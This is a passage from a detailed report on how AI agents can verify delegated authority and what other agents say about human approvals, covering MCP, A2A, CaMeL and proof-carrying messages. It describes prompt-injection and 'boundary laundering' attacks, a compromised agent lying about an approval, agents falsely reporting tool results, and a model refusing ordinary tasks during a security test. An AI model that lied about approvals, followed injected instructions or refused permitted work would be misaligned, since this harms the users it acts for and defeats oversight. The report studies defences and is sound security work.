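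*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a design for American federal agencies, has a central service sign delegations, which agents can't sign themselves. An agent that wants to delegate asks the service for a token, and the service issues one only if the proposed permissions are no wider than the agent's own. The service is ordinary software, so nobody can persuade it to make an exception, although one of its checks does use a language model's judgement. It also intercepts the agents' calls to other software, blocks any not on a list derived from their permissions, and checks the type of output that comes back.

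### What is proved and what is estimated

South and colleagues offer a design, use cases and a legal analysis. They leave for future work the question of how reliably a model translates instructions into rules, so Alice can't learn from their paper how often the translation would be wrong.

Prakash built AIP in two programming languages and measured its speed. Checking a chain of five delegations took less than a millisecond. In a test where one agent delegated to another and both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, extending and verifying the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds of the 2.75-second total. The tests ran on one machine, so they leave out network delays, but they suggest that checking signatures wouldn't noticeably slow agents down.

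AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in a security test, which ran six kinds of attack 100 times each. The attacks included expired tokens, altered tokens and attempts to use a tool outside the permitted scope. Because the checks follow fixed rules, repeating an attack adds little evidence, and the result is closer to six successes than to 600. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds. The two it missed were too many delegations and a blank reason, which violate rules that AIP itself introduced. The comparison shows that AIP enforces its own rules, but it is weaker evidence of how much safer those rules would make a company.

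Cryptography alone isn't enough, because the verifier still has to compare each limit with the one before, so Prakash assumes an honest and correct verifier. The budget is only a ceiling written in the token. According to the paper, the verifier checks at the time of use that the budget is not negative, but it doesn't add up what agents have spent. Alice's payment tool would therefore have to compare the $9,000 with the ceiling itself and keep its own running total.

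Patil separates proof from estimate more explicitly. SentinelAgent has seven properties, six of which follow fixed rules. For example, a delegation never widens authority, and an auditor can trace any action back through the tokens to the person who started the chain. Patil wrote these six as a formal specification and checked it with a model checker, a program that explores every state the specification can reach. It examined 2,744,789 states in the largest configuration and found no violation.

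This is strong evidence for the design, at least at the size Patil checked. It doesn't cover the prototype's code, about 350 lines, where a mistake could break any of the six properties. Patil acknowledges this and compares the guarantee to one that depends on a correct compiler.

The seventh property is that each delegated task stays true to what the human originally wanted. SentinelAgent checks this by searching for suspicious words and using a small language model to judge whether the new task contradicts the original goal. Without special training, the model caught 1.7% of malicious delegations. After training on 190 examples, it caught 88.3% (±8.5 points across the test rounds). But in a separate test, the intent check caught only 3 of 23 carefully reworded malicious tasks.

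Patil argues that no fixed procedure could judge intent from wording without errors. The argument rests on an analogy with a theorem about computer programs and on eight ambiguous instructions, so it isn't a proof, but the examples are persuasive. An instruction to archive processed applications with full documentation could be normal record-keeping or a way to keep data without permission.

With all its checks running, SentinelAgent stopped 150 of 150 attacks and blocked none of 366 harmless requests. The list of permitted calls stopped 130 of the attacks and the output check stopped the other 20, so the intent check was not needed for any of them. Patil wrote both the attacks and the defence, and acknowledges building the attack categories so that one of the checks could catch them. A second round of 45 attacks that used different techniques also failed. A perfect score on these tests is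 weak evidence that SentinelAgent would stop an attacker who has studied it.

SentinelAgent's list identifies permitted calls by their type and address. In Alice's case, a payment of $2,000 and a payment of $9,000 could go through the same address, and the check would not distinguish them. Patil concedes that SentinelAgent can't catch the misuse of a permitted call. As with AIP, someone would have to add a rule that checks the amount and the account.

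### Cancelling a grant

If Alice discovers on Tuesday that the purchasing agent is compromised, she will want to cancel its grant, which still has a day to run. The planner signed that grant under Alice's own grant to the planner, and both signatures remain valid, so the gate will keep accepting it unless the gate receives notice that she has cancelled it.

The simplest remedy is to make grants expire quickly. Lampson and colleagues gave delegations a lifetime of about 30 minutes, after which the holder had to ask for a new one. Prakash recommends less than an hour and leaves a full cancellation system to a later version. If Alice withdrew a 30-minute grant at a random moment, it would remain usable for another 15 minutes on average, long enough for software to make a payment.

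Short lifetimes also conflict with the reason for signing in advance. If each grant lasts half an hour, covering a week takes 336 of them, and Alice can't sign them all, especially while she's on a plane. She could leave her private key on a server that renews the grant for her, but anyone who broke into that server could then sign anything in her name.

Lampson and colleagues found a way around this. Alice signs one grant for the whole week and then puts her key away. The grant is valid only together with a second signature, which a company server renews every 30 minutes. To cancel the grant, Alice tells the server to stop. An attacker who takes over the server can at worst keep a cancelled grant valid until Friday, but can't create a grant for $9,000, because that would also need Alice's signature.

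SentinelAgent instead has the gate check with the central service before every high-risk action, which for Alice would include payments. Cancellation then takes effect immediately, but no payments can go through while the service is down. Patil simulated three copies of the service, any two of which could together approve a token. The system kept working when one copy was lost or corrupted, and it correctly stopped approving tokens when two had crashed.

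Cancelling a grant should also cancel everything that agents derived from it. SentinelAgent does this by marking a token and all its descendants as revoked. OAuth token exchange does not generally do this. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so the purchasing agent's token could outlive the one it came from. Alice's company would have to build that link itself or keep token lifetimes short.

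### Trusting whoever vouches for Alice's key

Every chain of grants starts with a key that the gate treats as Alice's. Whoever maintains the record of which key is hers can impersonate her. If an attacker gets her public key replaced with their own in the company's key register, they can sign a grant for $9,000 that will pass every check in the table.

Patil's design puts this trust in a single central service, and according to the paper, all the guarantees are void if someone compromises it. South and colleagues rely on an identity provider, which could be a company such as Google. They note that the provider could track which services an agent uses, and that authorizing an agent at each new service may require another sign-in. Skipping those sign-ins would be more convenient but would weaken the assurance that a token is recent and valid.

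Prakash avoids a central provider by having organisations publish their agents' public keys on their own web domains. Each key is in a document that the agent signs with the matching private key. According to the paper, this lets a verifier detect a forged document even if an attacker has hijacked the domain. But this works only if the verifier already knows the genuine public key. Otherwise, the attacker can create a new key pair, publish the new public key in a document signed with the new private key, and pass the check.

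Alice's company could keep its own register of keys to avoid depending on outsiders. The register's administrator could then replace Alice's key with another and authorise payments in her name, perhaps without anyone having intended to give them that power. Requiring a second administrator to sign every change of key would make this harder, but it would also slow Alice's recovery if she lost her phone.

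## Which of these checks do today's agent systems and standards provide?

Few companies would build all this from scratch. Alice's company would more likely use agents from a ready-made framework, connecting them to tools through MCP and to each other through A2A. As of December 2026, these products and standards can show which program is making a request, and often whose account it is using. Without modification, none of them lets the payment tool trace a request back through several agents to something Alice agreed to.

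### MCP covers the last step

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) came out on July 28, 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of MCP's software kits at more than 400 million at the time. Under *Authorization* (2026), the part of the release on access rights, developers may leave authorization out. If they include it, an agent that calls a tool over the web must present an OAuth access token. Anyone who holds such a token can use it, but the tool's server must reject tokens meant for a different server, so a token stolen from the company's calendar won't work at the payment tool. Tools that run on the agent's own machine fall outside these rules and take their credentials from the machine's settings.

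Suppose Alice has logged in and let the payments agent use the payment tool for her. When the agent asks the tool to send $9,000, the tool can confirm that the token is genuine, current, meant for this tool and valid for payments. The token passes all these checks, but the purchasing agent lied one step earlier, in a conversation that MCP doesn't cover.

The tool could still catch the payment by requiring an extra scope. Scopes are short labels in MCP tokens for what the holder may do, such as reading or writing files. A server can require an extra scope depending on the details of a request, and the agent then returns to the authorization server, which can ask the user to approve it. A payment tool that required an extra scope for payments to new accounts would involve Alice before the $9,000 was sent. But she would be approving a scope, and under the specification agents are supposed to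 keep the scopes they have when they request more, so unless the scope is specific to that payment, her approval for one new account could also cover the next.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires a tool that calls another service to use a separate token for that service and not pass on the one it received. This keeps a token from working at services it wasn't issued for, but MCP doesn't require the new token to record who made the original request, so the request may no longer be traceable to Alice.

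The July release made six changes to authorization. For example, an agent must now check which authorization server sent a response, if the response identifies one. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes all six as clarifications of established practice. In *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, the security vendor Tigera approves of the changes but points out that agent identity, delegation and audit "still sit outside the spec".

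Many servers don't do even what the specification describes. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a measurement of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication. Some of those may be public tools with nothing to protect. The same researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### A2A identifies the agent next door

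A2A, now hosted by the Linux Foundation, covers the message from the purchasing agent to the payments agent, which MCP does not. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), version 1.0 of A2A requires an authorization check on every operation and lets each caller see only the tasks it is entitled to. For the $9,000 request, these checks would confirm only that the purchasing agent sent it and is allowed to send requests.

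A2A's 2025 specification handled identity in the web connection that carries messages, not in the messages themselves. Each connection links only two agents, so if the planner forwards a request from the purchasing agent, the payments agent's software can identify only the planner. The connection doesn't verify any claim in the message about where the request began.

Version 1.0 also sets out exactly how to sign an agent card, the document in which an agent publishes its address, its skills and how to log in to it. An attacker who can alter a card can redirect another agent's work by changing the address, unless the card is signed and someone checks the signature. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* reports that, under the specification, publishers may sign their cards and clients should verify any signature they find. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to switch on signing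 and verifying separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

Even a verified card doesn't show what a human has approved. Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), a guide for developers, that the signature shows that nobody has changed the card, and the client must still decide whether it trusts the organisation behind the key. The purchasing agent's card would pass both checks. It accurately describes an agent that buys things for Alice's company, but it contains no information about this week's approvals.

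The most useful A2A feature for Alice lets an agent that needs a credential or a human's approval pause its task, mark it as waiting for authorization and explain why. The agent that sent the task can then answer, refuse or pass the question up to whoever it is working for. But the payments agent got its task from the purchasing agent, so any question about whether Alice approved goes first to the agent that lied about it.

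Two rules in the protocol limit the damage. The pause does not itself authorize anything, and credentials should arrive separately, over a channel controlled by the agent that asks for them. The protocol therefore allows a grant that Alice signed or an answer she gives the payments agent directly, but a plain "yes" from the purchasing agent would be another relayed approval.

### Eight requirements, and who meets them

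MCP and A2A are protocols, and a company also needs software to run its agents. *Delegation Without Trust*, dated August 31, 2026, examines three popular frameworks for this (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) along with MCP. It assumes that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes, and derives eight requirements for limiting the agent to what someone has delegated to it. The three frameworks meet none of these requirements by default. The paper rates MCP twice, once alongside the frameworks and once alongside other standards, and the two ratings are slightly inconsistent.

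| Requirement | MCP beside the frameworks | MCP beside other standards |
|---|---|---|
| Every step's authority traces back to a human's grant | Partial | Partial |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | No | No |
| A credential works only for its holder | Partial | Partial |
| Credentials expire quickly | Yes | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial | No |
| Cancelled authority stops working promptly | Partial | No |
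| A complete record exists that nobody can quietly alter | No | Partial |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | Partial | Partial |

The first row rates MCP generously, since the paper itself says that MCP provides no record of delegation from one agent to another. So does the fourth, because MCP only recommends short-lived tokens. The paper presents its ratings of standards as its authors' reading and invites readers to challenge them. The two columns match on the row that matters most to Alice after the first, which shows that nothing in MCP stops an agent from passing on more authority than it should.

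The frameworks' score of zero is less damning than it sounds, because none of them is presented as an authorization system and a developer can add checks to any of them. The researchers ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model, and judged CrewAI and AutoGen by inspecting their code. They cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic of LangGraph and two other toolkits, which found that none of them, by default, rechecks a call's actual values before running it. In Alice's case, those values are the $9,000 and the account number.

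The paper's own remedy is a broker that sits between the agents and their tools. For each delegation, the broker issues a new, narrower token that expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. It also checks every tool call without consulting a model. The paper compares this broker with a system that gives all agents the same broad credential and lets their models decide what to do. In an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions and 2,000 random delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 under the broad credential and an average of 1.5 under the broker.

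The size of that gap depends on the test environment. The 1.5 actions are the ones in the sub-agent's delegated task, so a test with ten times as many available actions would have made the same broker look ten times better. The paper acknowledges this and instead emphasizes that the damage stays within the delegated task, however large the system grows. That limit would stop the purchasing agent from using the payment tool directly. It would do less to stop the false claim from working, because paying suppliers is the payments agent's task. The broker also defines an action by the tool and what the tool acts on, so Alice's company would have to add a limit on the payment amount.

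The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Random guessing practically never produces a valid message authentication code, so the token result mainly rules out gross programming errors. As the researchers expected, an attacker who could present the victim's identity was able to use the victim's stolen token, so the design depends heavily on whatever establishes each agent's identity. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

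Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, connected it to any of the frameworks, or tested it with a live model. Their commercial interest is a good reason to be wary of the comparison, since a careful company could narrow its agents' credentials without buying anything. It is less of a reason to doubt the finding about defaults, which anyone can check in the frameworks' public code.

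### Two surveys of the gap

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources and rated ten standards, laws and guidelines in April. They considered only one ready for use, a pair of specifications called WIMSE and SPIFFE that give each running program a short-lived certificate. The certificate identifies the program but doesn't grant it any authority. They rated OAuth, MCP and A2A as partial answers. They found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of agents trace the authority back to the human who gave it. They also listed weaknesses in MCP, including one that is central to Alice's problem: a tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent that justified it.

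Some companies have built such chains for themselves. *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, by the identity software vendor Oleria, describes a system that Uber published in May 2026. Whenever one Uber agent calls another, it exchanges its token for a narrower one that records who is acting for whom. Amazon's cloud service has offered a similar exchange since April. These systems are consistent with the survey, because Uber adapted the OAuth standard to its own auditing needs, and another company's payment tool might not be able to read the result. They suggest that Alice's company, which runs all three of its agents, could build its own chain without waiting for a standard.

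In November, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) went further and examined what a valid credential leaves unsettled. The paper argues that MCP and A2A standardise the identity of the two endpoints and some coarse scopes, so a restriction can be lost between two components that both work correctly. For example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, and the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks that permission correctly and would deliver any message to anyone.

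Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a formula. Let *P* be the policy that the user approved, *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it, and *E*(*M*(*P*)) everything those credentials and rules make possible. A translation α describes these effects in the policy's own terms, and *A*(*P*) is the set of effects that the policy allows. Then:

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The system must make possible only what the user allowed. Alice's policy allows up to $5,000 for one supplier this week. If her company implements it with a token for "making payments", the token also makes it possible to send $9,000 to a new account. The condition therefore fails as soon as the company issues the token, even if no agent ever lies. A company could look for this fault before an attack, but software can do so only if both the policy and the tool's effects are written in a form it can evaluate.

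The survey also explains why restricting the format of messages doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a system lets a source answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether someone has approved a document for release. This leaves little room for an injected instruction, but a false "yes" still releases the document. The system also needs to check whether the source has the authority to say yes. By the same reasoning, the payments agent could rely on a trusted directory for a supplier's account number, but not for authorisation to add a new supplier.

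If two agents share Alice's spending limit and check the remaining balance at the same moment, both may see $5,000 and each spend it. Zhou and Zhang propose that the system check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step. If a payment then times out, the money should stay reserved until the bank reports what happened, because the payment may have gone through.

The surveys differ on how hard the problem is. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineering alone won't close the gaps, because no credential can show why an agent acts as it does. They are right about credentials, but a tool gate can stop the $9,000 payment regardless of anyone's motives. Her case looks more like the one Zhou and Zhang describe, in which most of the parts exist but the restrictions aren't passed from one part to the next.

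### Drafts and meetings

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many of the internet's other technical standards, has received several proposals to fill the gap. None of those described below is a standard. They are drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after six months unless somebody renews them.

The IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (March 2026) covers the first step, in which a human authorises an agent to carry out a particular operation. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (Liu, 2026) would cover the later steps by adding an ordered list of delegations to the token, and the authorization server would vouch for each entry. According to the IETF site, an entry can also include the limits on that delegation and a confirmation from the agent that delegated. The draft's June version expires on December 8, 2026.

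Two drafts from August address delegation chains that cross company boundaries. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that often only the issuer's own policy stops a later agent from exceeding an earlier one's authority, and an outsider can't verify this limit from the token. IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026) would let a verifier check the whole chain offline, including the conditions attached to each grant, without a new credential format. The two drafts overlap with each other and with the actor-chain draft by Prasad and colleagues, and a supplier's software could not be expected to support all three.

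Other participants want better records rather than better credentials. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) is meant to let an investigator reconstruct the full chain from a user's intent to the final action. In May, Kühlewind requested a session that could lead to a working group on the subject (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined the request on July 6, according to the history on Kühlewind's IETF page, but the session took place at the next opportunity, IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. Such sessions test whether there is enough interest and agreement to start work, so interoperable records of this kind are probably still some way off.

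The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at a similarly early stage. According to Otsuka and colleagues, NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 with five areas of focus, including authentication, authorization and prompt injection, but no guidance on implementation. That month, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on standards for agents. On August 27, NIST published a blog post, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation.

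### The people behind the agents

Under all of these proposals, services would learn more about the agents that contact them, and so about the people those agents work for. Flanagan (2026) raised this concern after attending IETF 127, in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* A website already learns something from a visitor who looks at flights. It would learn much more from an agent with instructions to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets its user to a job interview without the employer finding out. If several services could link the agent's visits, they could assemble a detailed picture of the user's life.

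Flanagan argues that different purposes call for different information, but doesn't reject identification. A service can establish that an agent is authorized to do something without learning who authorized it. A supplier that receives an order from Alice's company needs to know that the company will pay, but probably doesn't need Alice's name, her total budget or the names of the other agents involved.

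The IETF draft *Agent-SD-JWT* (February 2026) proposes dividing an agent card into separately hashed parts, so that the agent could reveal some and hide the rest while the issuer's signature still verified. This would hide the card's contents better than the agent's identity, because two services that see the same signature can compare records and recognise the agent.

Investigators need to link events that privacy requires keeping separate, and Otsuka and colleagues doubt that cryptography can remove this conflict. Even a perfect proof that reveals nothing beyond what it proves leaves a trace that someone requested it, and many such traces together show what an organisation's agents are doing. The survey found no framework that meets both needs. I expect few people would object to full records of Alice's internal payments, since the company already knows who runs its finance department.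 The privacy objection is stronger when a person's own agent deals with strangers.

### Who decides which agents get in

Some systems for identifying agents also concentrate power. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an extension that makes an organisation's identity provider the "authoritative decision-maker" on access to MCP servers. The MCP team declared it stable in June 2026, and Okta was the first provider to support it. Employees log in once, and their agents connect to every server that an administrator has approved, with no further consent screens. The team had sensible reasons for the extension. Employees faced too many prompts, and security staff had no central control or record.

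This would help Alice by letting an administrator block the purchasing agent's software from the payment server entirely. But the extension grants access according to the user's groups and roles, and as head of finance she has a powerful role. Without narrower limits for each agent, her agents could inherit more access than she would have granted them one at a time.

Atlassian, which supports the extension, answers part of the objection about power by pointing out that the provider only issues a signed statement about the user, and the service's own authorization server still decides whether to issue an access token. But a compromised provider could still vouch to every connected service that an impostor is Alice.

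Requiring credentials can also exclude hobbyists and small firms, which often can't afford to manage them for their agents as large companies can. Otsuka and colleagues warn that services which turn away agents without credentials will sort them by their owners' resources, and that employees whose useful agents get blocked will move them to unmonitored places. Decentralised identity systems don't avoid this, because someone still has to run the registries and the lists of cancelled credentials. The survey suggests research into demanding strong credentials only for high-risk decisions. A small firm's agent could then request a price list without credentials, and would need proof of a human's authority only when it tried to spend money.

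## How can an agent check what another agent reports about the human?

Today's standards let the payments agent verify that the $9,000 message came from the purchasing agent, but its only evidence that Alice approved the payment is the purchasing agent's claim. Ghosh (2026) writes in *PCM* that a lying agent that signs with its own key "signs its own lie".

Provenance, the record of where a statement came from and whether anyone verified it, can help an agent check such reports. Inside one system, software can label each piece of text with its source, so that a colleague's words never count as Alice's. Between systems, a message can carry evidence that its sender could not have produced alone.

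### Labels that follow the data

Computer scientists call the labelling approach information-flow control. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts it with an ordinary permission check, which only allows or denies a request. Information-flow control labels data, tracks the labels as a program works with the data, and applies rules that depend on them. In an example from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a program reads something from the untrusted site phony.com, and the program's trust label drops to that site's level. When the program then tries to write somewhere that requires the user's level of trust, the system stops it with an error.

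CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies this idea to agents. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call. A "quarantined" model reads the emails, invoices or messages that the program will handle and extracts facts from them, such as an amount, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against a policy and allows or denies the call.

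Keeping the two models apart stops a hidden instruction from adding steps to the program. An attacker could still change a value, such as the account number in a payment the user really wanted, and the labels are meant to catch such changes. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount derives from an untrusted source.

Suppose the payments agent ran on CaMeL, with a policy that accepts amounts and accounts only from Alice or from the company's supplier register. The purchasing agent's message would arrive as data labelled "purchasing agent", and the software would refuse to pay $9,000 however convincing the message was. Unlike the word "unverified" in Hu's tests, the label would remain after summarizing, because the software stores it outside the text.

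But the software would refuse a true report just as firmly.

The policy also has to cover more than the amount and the account. Suppose Alice tells the payments agent to pay an invoice once she has approved it, and the program pays if the approval has arrived and otherwise waits. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that untrusted data can't add a step to such a program but can still determine which branch it takes, which they call branch steering. A false "yes" from the purchasing agent, the danger that Zhou and Zhang describe, would trigger the payment even though the amount and account came from trusted records.

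CaMeL's software can miss this kind of influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Garby and colleagues that a value can keep its trusted label even when an untrusted condition determined it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Fides, another system that labels an agent's data. On a test of 400 scenarios, Fides scored 0.52 at detecting which sources had influenced an action, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. The paper's own tool scored 0.93, but the same researchers built the tool and the test.

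Labels can also spread too far, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion. If every value picks up the label of everything that might have influenced it, soon every value in the system carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish one value from another.

### How much work still gets done

Agents protected by CaMeL complete fewer tasks, though reports differ on how many fewer. Most reports use AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as banking and travel, with planted attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adaptation of CaMeL's released code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. A competitor made that adaptation, so the count of 29 may understate what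 CaMeL can do.

Tasks that require an agent to look at a screen are harder still, because the privileged model has to plan for every screen without seeing any. Foerster and colleagues' system kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance on these tasks.

### When one agent becomes another's user

CaMeL was designed for one agent with one user. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on teams in which a lead agent calls specialists as if they were tools, and each specialist treats its caller as its user. They gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL and asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction hidden in the applicant database caused the team to also email the data to an outsider.

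The agent that read the database and the lead agent both followed their original programs. But the lead agent put text from the database into its request to the third agent, whose privileged model read the whole request as the user's own words. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any team with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data shape an agent's program. Their only assumption is that agents can pass on what their tools return.

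The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. The first is the instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads and which must not depend on anything a tool returned. The second contains all other values with their labels, and the privileged model can't see it. Software enforces the split, so it doesn't rely on the lead agent's good behaviour.

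The researchers ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded without protection and the percentage of 97 ordinary tasks that each team completed.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Tasks done, no CaMeL | Tasks done, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks done, multi-CaMeL |
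|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 69 | 54 | 53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 87 | 73 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 78 | 38 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 76 | 42 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 28 | 13 | 7 |

Most of the security came from the original CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to zero is about nine attacks out of 4,745, all of them boundary laundering. That small number may understate the danger, because the attacks came from a general collection, and an attacker who knew about the weak point would target it.

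The two newest models' completion rates fell the least. Fable 5 refused more than half of the ordinary tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91% to 84%. GPT-5.5 lost 21 points, a large loss given that no attack had succeeded against it beforehand, though other attacks might have. On a second test, of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost only 8 points, while Fable 5 lost about 20. Most failures had the same cause as with a single agent. The program has to be complete before anyone has seen the data, so it can't add a step if the data turn out to require one.

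Multi-CaMeL would help Alice if an attacker hid an instruction in an invoice to reach the payments agent through an honest purchasing agent, but not if the attacker controlled the purchasing agent itself. When the purchasing agent calls the payments agent, it is the payments agent's user, so its instruction counts as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave the case of agents that talk as equals to future work.

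A network can verify who sent a message, but *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that the receiving agent may no longer have that information when it needs to apply a rule. The paper proposes attaching the verified source to the content as a label that the agent keeps. The label on the $9,000 message would still read "purchasing agent", so the payments agent needs evidence from someone else to check what the message reports about the human.

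### A log that the agent cannot write to

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), dates from October 2026 and combines three older ideas. In proof-carrying code, from the 1990s, the supplier of a program includes a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof with a small piece of software. Certificate Transparency uses public logs that can only grow to record the certificates websites use to identify themselves. SCITT, a more recent internet standard, extends such logs to signed statements about products in a supply chain.

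In PCM, the evidence is a record that someone other than the agent has written. A service called the signer holds all the keys and keeps the log. It should run under a different user account or on a different machine, out of the agents' reach. If the purchasing agent wanted Alice's approval, the process would go like this:

1. The purchasing agent tells the signer what it wants to do. The signer applies the company's policy, which may be to allow the action, deny it or ask a person, and records the decision.
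2. If the policy is to ask, the signer puts the question to Alice and records both the question and her answer.
3. The purchasing agent writes its message to the payments agent and attaches the records that support it. The signer signs the whole message in the purchasing agent's name and adds the time and a number that is used only once.
4. The payments agent's software checks the message and the records against the signer's public key, which it already has. It doesn't need to contact anyone.

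The payments agent also has to know that the attached records are really in the log, without downloading all of it. Suppose the log has eight records and Alice's answer is the fourth. The signer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. It signs the root together with the number of records. To show that the fourth record is in the log, the purchasing agent sends the record and three other hashes: *h*₃, *h*₁₂ (which covers records 1 and 2) and *h*₅₋₈ (which covers records 5 to 8). The payments agent's software computes *h*₄ from the record itself, and then:

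*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

*h*₁₋₄ = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

root = H(*h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₋₈)

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log if the root computed from the record and the proof's hashes matches the signed root. Any change to the record would produce a different root. A proof for a log of a million records needs only 20 hashes, because each extra hash doubles the number of records a proof can cover.

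An inclusion proof shows that the signer logged a record, but the record may only repeat what the agent reported. PCM marks who supplied each result. If an agent runs a tool itself and reports success, the signer logs the result as the agent's own report, which cannot prove a claim. A result counts as proof only if it came from separate software that ran the tool or from another source the agent doesn't control.

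*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a simpler, related scheme in which the software that runs an agent's tools signs a receipt for each call. If the model reports five results but the receipt shows three, the mismatch exposes the false report. Ghosh notes that these receipts use message authentication codes, so only someone with the secret key can check them.

### What it takes to prove that Alice approved

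PCM can currently prove four kinds of claim: that a test suite passed, that an agent reached a website, that it wrote a file, and that a person approved something. For an approval, the payments agent's software looks for three linked records: the proposed action, the question to Alice, and her answer. An early draft accepted her answer alone, but because agents name their own actions, an agent could have presented her consent to reading a file as consent to a refund.

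The records also need enough detail to check a report against. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) matches common claims with the evidence that would settle them, and rates a claim "undecidable" if a necessary field is missing. It points out that a current IETF draft requires audit records to state the requested action but not details such as the recipient. Such a record wouldn't show whether Alice had approved a payment to the new account. PCM's signer stores a keyed hash of such details. The sender can reveal the details of one action, and the receiver can check them against the hash without learning about any other action.

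Each claim gets one of three results. It is *proven* if an independent record establishes it, *failed* if the evidence is invalid or does not support it, and *unproven* if there is no evidence better than the agent's own report. One failed claim is enough to reject the whole message. An unproven claim leads to a verdict Ghosh calls "accept-unproven", meaning the receiver should treat the claim as only the sender's word. The name is unfortunate because badly written software could treat the verdict as permission to pay.

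A company can avoid that risk by requiring a grant for every payment. In PCM, the first grant in a chain exists only if a named person has approved its exact terms, and the signer checks that any later grant is no wider. Agents hold no signing keys, so they can't write grants themselves. Suppose Alice has approved a grant for up to $5,000 to the supplier's registered account. The table shows what could happen when the purchasing agent claims that she approved $9,000 to the new account.

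| What the purchasing agent sends | What the payments agent's software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | Only the agent's word | Claim unproven; message rejected if payments require a grant |
| The claim and an altered copy of Alice's approval | The record doesn't match its hash | Claim failed; message rejected |
| The claim and an approval from another agent's session | The record belongs to a different session | Claim failed; message rejected |
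| A request for $9,000 under the $5,000 grant | The amount and account are outside the grant | Message rejected |
| A request for $9,000 under a new grant that Alice has approved | Three linked records and a grant that fits | Claim proven; message accepted |

The last row is what separates PCM from a system of labels. A true relayed approval gets through, and the payments agent doesn't have to trust the agent that relayed it. (An approval can be real and still not fit the payment, which is a separate difficulty.)

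Alice would have to approve a new grant every day instead of signing once for the whole week, because PCM has no way to cancel a grant and the signer therefore limits the first grant in each chain to 24 hours. The technical overhead is small. A message with proof of approval is about 6 kilobytes, 13 times its size without proof, and takes one or two milliseconds to check. The sender also waits about a second for the signer to sign an up-to-date root.

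Ghosh recommends running the check before the receiving model reads the message, then showing the model each claim marked as proven or as something the sender says. PCM's results could then become labels like those described earlier, but the tool gate should still read the results directly.

### A test with 712 false messages

To test the protocol, Ghosh produced 926 messages from real test runs, web requests, file changes and human approvals. Of these, 712 were false in one of 16 ways, such as inventing an event, altering a record or widening a grant. Ghosh labelled the messages by what had actually happened and compared PCM with plain A2A and with models of six deployed protocols.

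| Protocol | What the receiver can check | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing in the message | 712 |
| A2A with signed agent cards | Who published the sender's card | 712 |
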